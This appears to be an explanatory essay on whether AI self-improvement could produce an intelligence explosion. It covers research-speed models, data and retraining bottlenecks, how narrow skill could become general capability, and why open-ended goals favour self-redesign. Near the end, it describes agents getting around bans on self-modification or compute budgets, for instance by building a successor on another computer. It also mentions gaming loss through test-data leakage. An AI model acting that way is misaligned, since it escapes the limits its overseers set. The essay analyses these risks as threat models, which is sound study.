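The slower of the two therefore sets the pace in the long run. If a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks only people can do by μ%, an explosion requires both

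λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

Full automation is unnecessary. It is enough for the human share to keep shrinking quickly, say from 10% to 1% to 0.1%.

Tadepalli then compares each kind of progress with the growth of research labour. He pools four sources and estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The returns to efficiency, the counterpart of r, are 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

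For capability, Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still done by people. In his calculation, the returns to capability come to 3.45.

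He ran 200,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty in these inputs:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only efficiency falls short | 37% |
| Only capability falls short | 7% |
| Both fall short | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only span the range of published estimates. He is more confident that the more likely bottleneck is efficiency, which had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

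The capability figure is more uncertain than the simulations reflect. It assumes that longer horizons on METR's software and research tasks remove a constant fraction of *all* the remaining work in AI research. If the last tasks are hard because their results are difficult to check, rather than because they take a long time, the human share could shrink much more slowly. The problem of the students also applies here on a smaller scale, because within each task the model treats outstanding work as equivalent to cheap, adequate work. The model leaves out superhuman judgement about which research to pursue, which could make an explosion faster. It also leaves out compute for experiments, which would be a bottleneck in addition to the two it includes.

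### Training each new model

A better training method improves the AI models doing the research only after the company uses it to train a new model, because a model's abilities lie in the internal numbers set during training. Better tools and cheaper ways to run a model avoid this delay.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the loop. It starts from a rough guess that software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In the research equation, this means λ−β is 0.2. For the loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where a single doubling was enough, retraining would raise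 the number to two.

This estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. If AI suddenly automated research while a run still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. In one of Forethought's simulations, software capability goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining, 16 months with it, and 10 months if training runs start at 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already short when it begins or the gains that need no retraining are large. The delay would also be longer if developers could not shorten runs by splitting training into enough parallel work.

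### Data that does not exist yet

AI companies can check code automatically, and they have an enormous stock of it to train on. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most other work offers neither advantage. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become good at the things they get to practise.
2. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but does not record how someone did it. Training on it is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games.
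3. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples.
4. Simulation cannot fill the gap. An AI that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation is realistic. In markets, the information does not exist until people reveal their preferences by what they buy.

Reed concludes that AI will acquire most skills only through slow, expensive use in the real world. A system that improved itself in isolation would get better at tests but not at the work. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test.

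This argument is about how quickly superhuman AI research would lead to superhuman ability at everything else. Even if it is right, AI could still become extremely good at AI research first. But Reed told the news site Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI research itself includes skills that take real experience, such as research taste and running enormous computing clusters. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, collecting the data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, described a shortage of experts. He needs top security testers to create exercises in resisting attacks, and there are few to hire.

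Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research, but argues that it would not prevent an intelligence explosion afterwards. Learning methods transfer well between tasks, even though trained models transfer poorly. For example, the AlphaZero method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. AI researchers could therefore develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, test it on a wide range of digital tasks, and then apply it elsewhere. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from for each job, though companies might refuse to hand over the records.

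Forethought expects two slowdowns during the explosion itself. The first comes from a limit on the quality of data that people can supply. Beyond that limit, AI has to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought calls the second slowdown a "paradigm tax". Present models learned about the transformer partly from the millions of posts and programs people have written about it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such collection, and today's models don't learn much from a single write-up.

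Forethought argues that these handicaps lengthen every step without stopping the acceleration. Suppose AI would have taken four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one month from there to superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still four times as fast. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. This reasoning depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If good examples become steadily harder to create or check as AI moves further beyond people, each step will be delayed more than the last, and the loop could slow down.

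### Friction inside AI companies

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI already helps to improve AI. But he expects losses at every stage to add up, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He gives three reasons.

- *Automated research is narrow.* Agents are good at improving one measure, such as a model's loss on a test. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in training a model after pretraining lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without damaging the model's other abilities.
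- *Extra agents add less and less.* Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people have to direct them. One researcher can manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.
- *People control the resources.* Executives and research leaders decide which projects get the chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth over to AI systems to use unsupervised.

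Lambert offers these as a practitioner's judgement, without measuring how large the losses are. Two of them also depend on people remaining in charge of the work, which they would not be in a fully automated loop. The point about similar ideas would still apply, and it corresponds to a low λ in the research equation. Estimates of r already include duplication among human researchers, but if copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do, the true r for AI researchers is lower than the historical estimates.

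In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, that impressive AI statistics translate into much smaller gains in progress, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

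Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says he could be the next to do so. Chan and colleagues, writing in the same month, agree that AI's contribution to research had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Even a loop that later becomes strong would probably start weak. If AI supplies 10% of research labour, doubling its output adds only 10% to the total, compared with 90% if it supplies 90% of the labour.

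### Which brakes stop acceleration

A constraint that lengthens every cycle of self-improvement by the same proportion only delays an intelligence explosion. Missing data probably has this effect, as long as the slowdown it causes does not keep growing. So does retraining, until training runs can't get any shorter and growth settles into the steady exponential that Ord describes.

A constraint can stop the acceleration outright only if it tightens as software improves. Experiments become such a constraint if they must grow with the largest models and labour cannot replace them. Tasks that only people can do also stop the acceleration if their share of research shrinks too slowly. Duplicated work stops it if λ falls below β.

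Forethought's article on data adds another limit on compute: some algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. If progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, r would be half as large. Halving the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, which is below the threshold. Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. A company could loosen the limits on compute by continuing to add chips, but the time factories take to make those chips would then slow the loop.

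## How skill at one task can become general capability

A self-improvement loop does not necessarily make a system more general, even if nothing slows it down. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, improved itself far past human play but could still only play games. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. Before moving, the program uses these estimates to explore hundreds of continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict how the games ended, which improves the next search.

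David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any person, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

More training of this kind could only have made AlphaZero better at its games, because its reward came from their results, which depend only on what happens on the board. Training changed the numbers inside the network but not the learning method, and each game needed a separately trained network. A narrow system could lead to general capability if its task required broad knowledge, if its task was building other AI systems, or if its skills carried over to new tasks. Even if no single system did, many narrow systems might together cover most work.

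### Predicting text

Predicting the next token is a single task, but the text can be about anything. Suppose a sentence begins "The 9:40 from Leeds took 95 minutes and arrived at". A model that knows only English grammar has to spread its guesses over many times of day. A model that can add puts nearly all the probability on 11:15. The route from this task to general capability has four steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever helps the model predict the next token.
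2. The easy gains come first, from spelling, grammar and common phrases.
3. Most of what is left depends on the subject of the text, so the model can predict it better only by picking up facts, arithmetic, the rules of programming languages or the way an argument works.
4. The training text covers most subjects, so the model acquires some ability in most of them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that training a predictor on a very large body of data is central to modern AI, and that the field's many other methods mostly harness the intelligence this training produces. He also calls the predictor a compressor, because the two are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, a program can store that token in one bit. At one quarter, it needs two bits, so better prediction means a smaller file.

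Pachocki links new abilities to particular levels of pretraining loss. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and that models began to benefit from reasoning in written steps at that level. Once the loss fell below 0.8, Pachocki wrote, "transformative capabilities" emerged in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.8 raises the probability a model typically assigns to the right token only from about 40% to 45%.

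Two coincidences of this kind are weak evidence, because OpenAI also changed many other things about its training over the same years. GPT-3, released in 2020, is a clearer example. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, yet it could do simple arithmetic, translate and complete analogies when prompted. The essayist Gwern took its unpredicted ability to learn from prompts as a sign that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens.

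Learning from human text doesn't necessarily limit a model to human ability. A scientific paper may report a measurement that took a year to make. A model that could predict that measurement from the paper's introduction would know something the researchers didn't know when they started. Predicting text therefore leaves room for superhuman skill, though training may not produce it.

Step 3 is the weak point, because a model can also lower its loss by memorising patterns that fail on unfamiliar problems. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tracked models at many points during training and found that they often jumped suddenly between shallow pattern-matching and reasoning that generalises. Anyone who checked the models at only a few points would have seen loss and test scores improve together. Some intermediate versions generalised better than the final one.

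Loss is also an average over every token, so it does not show which abilities a model has gained. After OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining, including the shift to models that reason at length before they answer.

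Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pointing out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149.

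Open models, whose weights anyone can download, show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a broad capability index rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when he measured prediction on code, web pages or miscellaneous text. This consistency is useful because OpenAI's own figures come from a sample of its code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Ivanov is unsure whether his result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

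These findings are consistent with Pachocki's argument, since he says that other methods *harness* what prediction has built. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software helps the model apply it. On this view, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o because it made better use of what a similar base model already knew. But if later training creates new abilities, loss reflects only some of the sources of general capability.

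### A narrow researcher that builds a general successor

A system could also become general through what it builds. Chalmers had already noted that the self-improvement loop might run on a single ability, such as programming. If that ability were AI research, the steps would be:

1. A company has an AI system that matches its best researchers at improving training methods, whatever else the system can or can't do.
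2. The system finds a method that learns more from the same data and computing power.
3. The company uses the method to train a new model on material from many fields.
4. The new model is general because its training was broad, even though its designer was narrow.

A designer does not need to be good at a task to build a system that is. For example, none of the people who built AlphaZero could play Go nearly as well as it could.

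The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks step 1 is at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. His main reason is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, which he recounts like this:

- In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers.
- In 2024, they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition.
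- In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Earlier in 2026, they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried, or that had similar solutions in the literature.
- About a month before his essay of 13 November 2026, an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in 88 hours.

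In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) describes much the same progress and expects it to continue for another year. A week after Patel's essay, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics in which AI has done best: problems with a clear statement and a checkable answer. AI systems do well on these because they are extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. Mathematicians solve such problems partly to understand the concepts involved, but AI companies are less interested in theory. They want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and Patel thinks deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Working through a long list of unglamorous ideas would therefore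 be far more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

He supports this with the example of the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier. By the time the transformer paper appeared in 2017, many researchers had seen that attention, a way for a model to draw directly on distant parts of a text, would help with long sequences and let more of the training run in parallel. A tireless system that had read everything might have combined these ideas sooner. But the example benefits from hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had many other ideas they could have combined, and most of the combinations would have failed.

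Ord had described the underlying difficulty three months earlier in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, which treats proof as one of several layers of mathematics. Mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation. Computers took over that layer in the twentieth century, and programs such as Mathematica later took over much of the routine algebra. AI is now taking over proof. It disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, and a set of ten proofs from OpenAI followed in August. Ord places the choice of questions and the invention of new fields above proof.

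Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. The statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. If there were 10⁸⁰ statements, a machine that settled one every microsecond would need about 3 × 10⁶⁶ years to settle them all. Judging how interesting each question was would take just as long, so a good mathematician must reach the important questions without generating more than a tiny fraction of the others. Ord adds that a question can contain most of the information in its answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the corresponding yes-or-no question already contains 199 of them.

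He sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. Developers have no good test of the skill, so they also lack good training data and a verifiable reward for teaching it. AI would have to learn it indirectly, by reading mathematics or learning to prove things.

Patel quotes Ord and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. His example is good evidence that AI can do important work without asking deep questions, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. A company already knows its question, which is what change to the training method would help most, but the possible answers are as numerous as Ord's mathematical statements. Testing one of them also takes chips and time, whereas a computer can check a finished proof quickly and with little computing power. A research system therefore needs the judgement to skip most of the bad ideas.

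Automatic scores support Patel's case better than the transformer's history does. Ord observes that someone could have explained curved and four-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. Euclid could not have learned from a score that a fourth dimension was worth exploring. By contrast, researchers who build and train a transformer soon see its value in a lower loss. AI research is easier to automate where such a score exists.

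Pretraining loss could also connect the two routes. A program can calculate it automatically, so it can serve as a verifiable reward, and if Pachocki is right, lowering it brings broad ability. A system whose only skill was lowering loss for a given amount of computing power would then produce general successors without understanding what made them general. But it could also lower the loss without improving anything else, such as by letting the test text slip into the training data or favouring models that match patterns. To catch this, the company would need other tests that cover abilities that are harder to score.

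### Carrying skills from one field to another

Developers have already made much progress with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works best in mathematics and programming. By practising problems whose answers a program can check, a model could learn habits that are useful in any field, such as splitting a problem into parts, testing an intermediate result and abandoning an approach that fails. It could then apply those habits to law or medicine, where it had no such practice.

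In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other areas. They compared the mathematics results of more than 20 open reasoning models with the same models' results in science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over.

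These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, some by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by imitation often lost general abilities, while those trained by reinforcement learning improved in mathematics and also did well in other fields. A likely reason is that imitation trains a model to write like someone else, while reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model can already produce. In the experiment, reinforcement learning changed the models' internal workings much less than imitation did.

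In other experiments, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to only some other tasks. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), collected 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on problems from other fields. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulating programs or reasoning about tables, they needed to train on problems from that same field. The first three fields are common in pretraining text, while the other three are rare. Chuxuan Hu and colleagues, in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), likewise found large gains on tasks similar to the training problems, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could disappear when a field required a different pattern of reasoning.

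Transfer may thus depend on what pretraining has already put into the model. Yang Yue and colleagues found further support for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. The training had made good answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve.

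Reinforcement learning can probably add new abilities to a model as well as bring out existing ones, at least with enough training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed at no matter how many attempts it had.

All these experiments used open models that were small by the standards of late 2026, and the leading companies now do far more of this training. The higher scores of o1 and o3 in Kaplan's comparison cannot settle whether skill at one task carries over to others, because broad measures of capability include skills that the companies train directly. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning. With that many, a model can become broadly capable by practising many tasks, even if little carries over between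 them. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments helped to cause some recent incidents, so unwanted habits can evidently carry over from training too.

Skills that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing good research questions, remain hard to teach. A company would have to rely on transfer from other tasks, on people's judgements or on results that take years to arrive. Salvaggio's doubt about verifiable rewards is about these skills, and experiments that train a model on mathematics and test it on logic puzzles do not measure them.

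### Many narrow services

Perhaps no single system has to be general. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each superhuman at its own task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report uses Google Translate as an example. A superintelligent version could handle hundreds of languages and complicated puns, but it would still be a translation program and would not turn itself into anything else. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. They might likewise build one service to design rockets and another to run election campaigns.

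General capability would then arise in steps, as developers build services for common tasks and then services that help build others, until the collection can do most intellectual work. According to the review, no service improves itself, and human researchers still put the results of AI research together. People could automate every part of that research, but the reviewer thinks few would choose to. Drexler's own report gives automation a larger role and treats automated AI research as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Many tools would each do part of the work, so the technology as a whole would improve without any machine rewriting itself.

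A collection like this fails at tasks that none of its services covers. The review's example is planning a defence against nuclear attack, which offers few past cases to train on and which people would approach with common sense built up from thousands of other subjects. Drexler accepts that some services will need broad knowledge, a detailed model of the world and the ability to learn as they go. He insists that such a system would still be a service and need not be an *agent*, meaning a system that pursues goals of its own in the world. He may be right about agency, but he is still accepting that at least one of the services would itself be general.

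Yudkowsky made a related objection in *Limited AGI* (2017). A general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers cannot simply give it different levels of ability in the two subjects. Abilities in particular fields often come from one general design. If that design is the cheapest way to get them, companies will build general systems even when they want only a few narrow skills.

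Events since 2019 mostly support Yudkowsky on this. According to the review, there was no reason to write one AI that could both translate and play Go, and its examples were separate programs. By 2026, a single language model could translate, write software and prove theorems. A similar change happened in mathematics within a year. In July 2024, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, one for formal proofs and one for geometry. A year later, general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Companies still sell separate AI products for programming, customer service or medicine, but these often run on the same few general models.

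### What a narrow loop needs before it widens

Ord points out that a narrow measure of ability can rise without limit while a broader one stays finite. Suppose a project is half programming and half work that AI cannot do. If programming becomes 10 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. If programming becomes 1,000 times as fast, the project goes just under twice as fast. Even if programming speed rose to infinity by next March, the project would only reach double speed. Tadepalli's model applies the same logic to AI research as a whole.

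Suppose AlphaZero's designers had let it rewrite its own learning method but still rewarded it only for winning. It might have found better ways to learn Go, and some of those might have worked on other problems too, but the self-improvement process would not have tested for that or favoured the methods that did. If the designers had instead scored each new method on how quickly it learned a hundred unrelated tasks, the process would have favoured general methods.

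Those tasks would also have needed outside data, which Reed expects to be scarce for most kinds of work. A Go program can produce all its own data because the rules determine who has won, but there are no such rules for determining whether a treatment cured a patient or a contract held up in court.

Unlike AlphaZero, the models in the loops that AI companies are now building start with broad capabilities, because they are trained on text about almost every subject before they do any AI research. No one has yet shown that these loops can extend from work a program can check to work it can't.

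## Tasks that end, tasks that do not, and the incentive to self-improve

How much a system gains from further improvement depends partly on whether its task has an end. AlphaZero could always gain from playing board games better, but it stayed narrow because its reward covered only those games.

### Five kinds of task

| Kind of task | Example | Is there an end? | What more ability brings |
|---|---|---|---|
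| Completable and checkable | Prove a theorem that is known to have a proof | Yes, and a program can check the result | An earlier finish |
| Completable, but of unknown length | Search for a proof that may not exist | Only if a proof exists | A better chance of finishing by any given date |
| Improvable towards a limit | Lower a model's prediction loss | No, but the possible gain is finite | Smaller and smaller gains |
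| Without limit | Compute more digits of pi | No | More digits |
| Moving | Beat a rival that is also improving | Only if the rival stops | A lead until the rival catches up |

A small change of wording can turn a task that ends into an endless one. "Compute 314 trillion digits of pi" can be completed, and Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports that two companies did it on a single server in nearly 110 days. "Compute as many digits of pi as possible" has no end. *Task goal*, an article on AI alignment, counts a goal as a task if an agent can satisfy it as fully as possible in a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not qualify, because more effort always gives a better result.

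Prediction loss has a floor because text contains things that nobody could foresee, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose a model's loss is 0.8, the floor is 0.5, and each round of research halves the remaining gap. The rounds lower the loss by 0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and so on, but never by more than 0.3 in total. The later reductions may still be valuable, since Pachocki links small drops in loss to large gains in ability.

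### What the halting problem rules out

People sometimes describe an endless task as one that can never be solved. In computer science, "unsolvable" has a stricter meaning, and the standard example is the *halting problem*: to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every case. The usual proof, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, goes like this:

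1. Suppose there is a program H that always reports correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives a program, it asks H whether that program halts when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. It loops forever if H reports "halts", and halts if H reports "loops".
3. Run D on its own code. If H reports that D halts, D loops. If H reports that D loops, D halts.
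4. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

The proof is about a method that works for every program. Many individual cases are easy because some programs halt after a few steps, as Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* explains. Others are extremely hard even though the program is tiny. In June 2024, researchers discovered Antihydra, a machine with only six internal states. According to the Busy Beaver Challenge wiki's *BB(6)*, determining whether it halts means solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

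A task can go on forever without containing anything unsolvable. A program that prints pi forever clearly never halts, and it will reach any digit you name if it runs for long enough. In Turing's original paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "well-behaving" machine is one that never halts and prints infinitely many digits.

The halting problem matters for searches of unknown length. A program can try every possible proof of a statement, shortest first, and stop when it finds a valid one. If no proof exists, the program runs forever. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard formal logic, whether it has a proof. An agent that starts such a search may therefore be unable to find out whether its task will end.

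An unsolvable problem can also create an endless task. Suppose a program checks whether other programs halt. It never gives a wrong answer, but sometimes it gives none. As in the proof above, someone can build a second program that waits for the checker's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. Any verdict would be wrong, so the checker gives none, and the second program waits forever. A mathematician who follows this reasoning knows that the second program never halts, and can add that fact to the checker. This makes the checker slightly better, but the same trick works against the new version and every later one.

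No general test can determine whether any given program will halt, but engineers can build programs that are certain to halt, for instance by giving them a fixed number of steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a constraint of this kind for AI systems, so that they always reach an end state.

### The case that most goals favour self-improvement

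In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves. He called this tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He explained why in a 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent chooses actions by how much they help its goal, and a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything it does afterwards, "forever".

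Omohundro expected attempts to forbid self-improvement to fail. A capable agent would try to get around a ban on editing its own code, perhaps by building a separate program to run the modified version. In a blog post, Omohundro (2016) argued that if better algorithms would help you play better chess, you should try to improve your algorithms. He thought the same logic applied to companies, committees and even bacteria. The exceptions he allowed were "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

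Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. These aims include better reasoning, along with survival, resources and better technology.

But Bostrom qualified the point about reasoning. An agent with access to reliable experts may need little intelligence of its own. Intelligence also takes time, effort and storage, and may not be worth them. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expected an agent to value becoming smarter *very* highly in the special case where its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it has a chance of becoming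 the first superintelligence.

More recent versions often leave these conditions out. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues simply that whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better by being smarter. That is a fair reason to expect some self-improvement, but it doesn't indicate how much.

### How much redesign a task justifies

The forum post *The advantage of not being open-ended* compares the choice of how much to self-improve to a woodcutter's decision about how long to sharpen an axe. If the woodcutter has ten trees to fell, sharpening is worthwhile until another minute of it saves only six seconds per tree. If there is only one tree, it may be best to start chopping at once.

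The same reasoning applies to a machine that redesigns itself. The numbers here are only illustrative. A task would take the machine 1,000 hours, but it can stop at any time to redesign itself, which takes 50 hours and doubles its speed.

| Redesigns | Hours spent on redesign | Hours spent on the task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| 2 | 100 | 250 | 350 |
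| 3 | 150 | 125 | 275 |
| 4 | 200 | 62.5 | **262.5** |
| 5 | 250 | 31.3 | 281.3 |

The total time is lowest after four redesigns. Each redesign takes 50 hours and halves the remaining work, so it saves time only if more than 100 hours of work remain.

A task a thousand times as long, which would take a million hours at the original speed, justifies fourteen redesigns. The total time is then about 761 hours, less than three times the total for the short task. Each doubling of the task's length justifies only one more redesign.

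If a task's length is unknown, a small chance that it is very long can justify a lot of preparation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the task needs 1,000 hours and a 10% chance that it needs a million. A machine that must do all its redesigns at the start should do ten to minimize its expected total time.

With an endless task, more than 100 hours of work always remain, so another redesign is always justified. Taken literally, this means the machine redesigns itself forever and never starts the task. Setting a deadline solves the problem. To produce as many digits of pi as possible by a given date, the machine should keep redesigning itself until no more than 100 hours are left, and then start printing. The later the deadline, the more redesigns it should do. Without a deadline there is no best plan, because the same plan with one more redesign would eventually produce more digits.

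*Discounting* means giving less weight to later results. Bostrom lists a high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology. In the example, a redesign doubles the output of an endless task but delays all of it by 50 hours. If results lose half their value with every 40 hours of delay, even the first redesign lowers the total value. If they lose half their value with every 100 hours, the first redesign raises the total value by 41%, and the next raises it by another 41%. A steady discount rate can therefore rule out redesign altogether, but if the first redesign is worthwhile, so are all the later ones.

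Longer redesign times matter more for tasks that end than for tasks that do not. If each redesign takes twice as long as the last, only two are worthwhile for the 1,000-hour task, which then takes 400 hours including the redesigns. Seven are worthwhile for the million-hour task, which then takes about 14,160 hours including the redesigns. For an endless task with no discounting, every redesign is still worthwhile because the machine eventually makes up for any finite delay.

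On a task with no end, the machine stops redesigning itself only if results lose value with delay and redesigns take longer and longer. Suppose results lose half their value with every 500 hours of delay, each redesign doubles the machine's speed, and successive redesigns take 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours. The first four are worthwhile but the fifth is not, so the machine stays at 16 times its original speed.

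In the research equation, λ equals β if every redesign takes 50 hours, and λ is below β if each redesign takes longer than the last. If λ is above β, the case for doing more redesigns is stronger than in the table.

*The advantage of not being open-ended* proposes using these calculations for safety. An AI system would get a fixed budget of computing steps for a task, write a plan for splitting it between self-improvement and the task itself, and wait for approval. One reader objected that a budget would not be enough if the goal were still open-ended, because the system could gain by evading it, for example by building a successor on another computer. A goal with a natural end would remove that incentive, though an agent might still keep checking that it had finished.

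### Why an endless task is neither enough nor necessary

A program that prints digits of pi has an endless task, but it will never improve, because it never compares its method with another one. People, however, have greatly improved such programs. In *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, Yee and Kondo report that their record of 10 trillion digits took 371 days, while their next record, 12.1 trillion digits, took about 94 days and was finished in 2013. That is nearly five times as many digits a day, which they credit to better software and newer hardware. The run of 314 trillion digits was more than 20 times as fast as the 2013 run. According to TechRadar's *Anyone for a slice of record pi*, it took less than half as long as the previous record, which had fewer digits.

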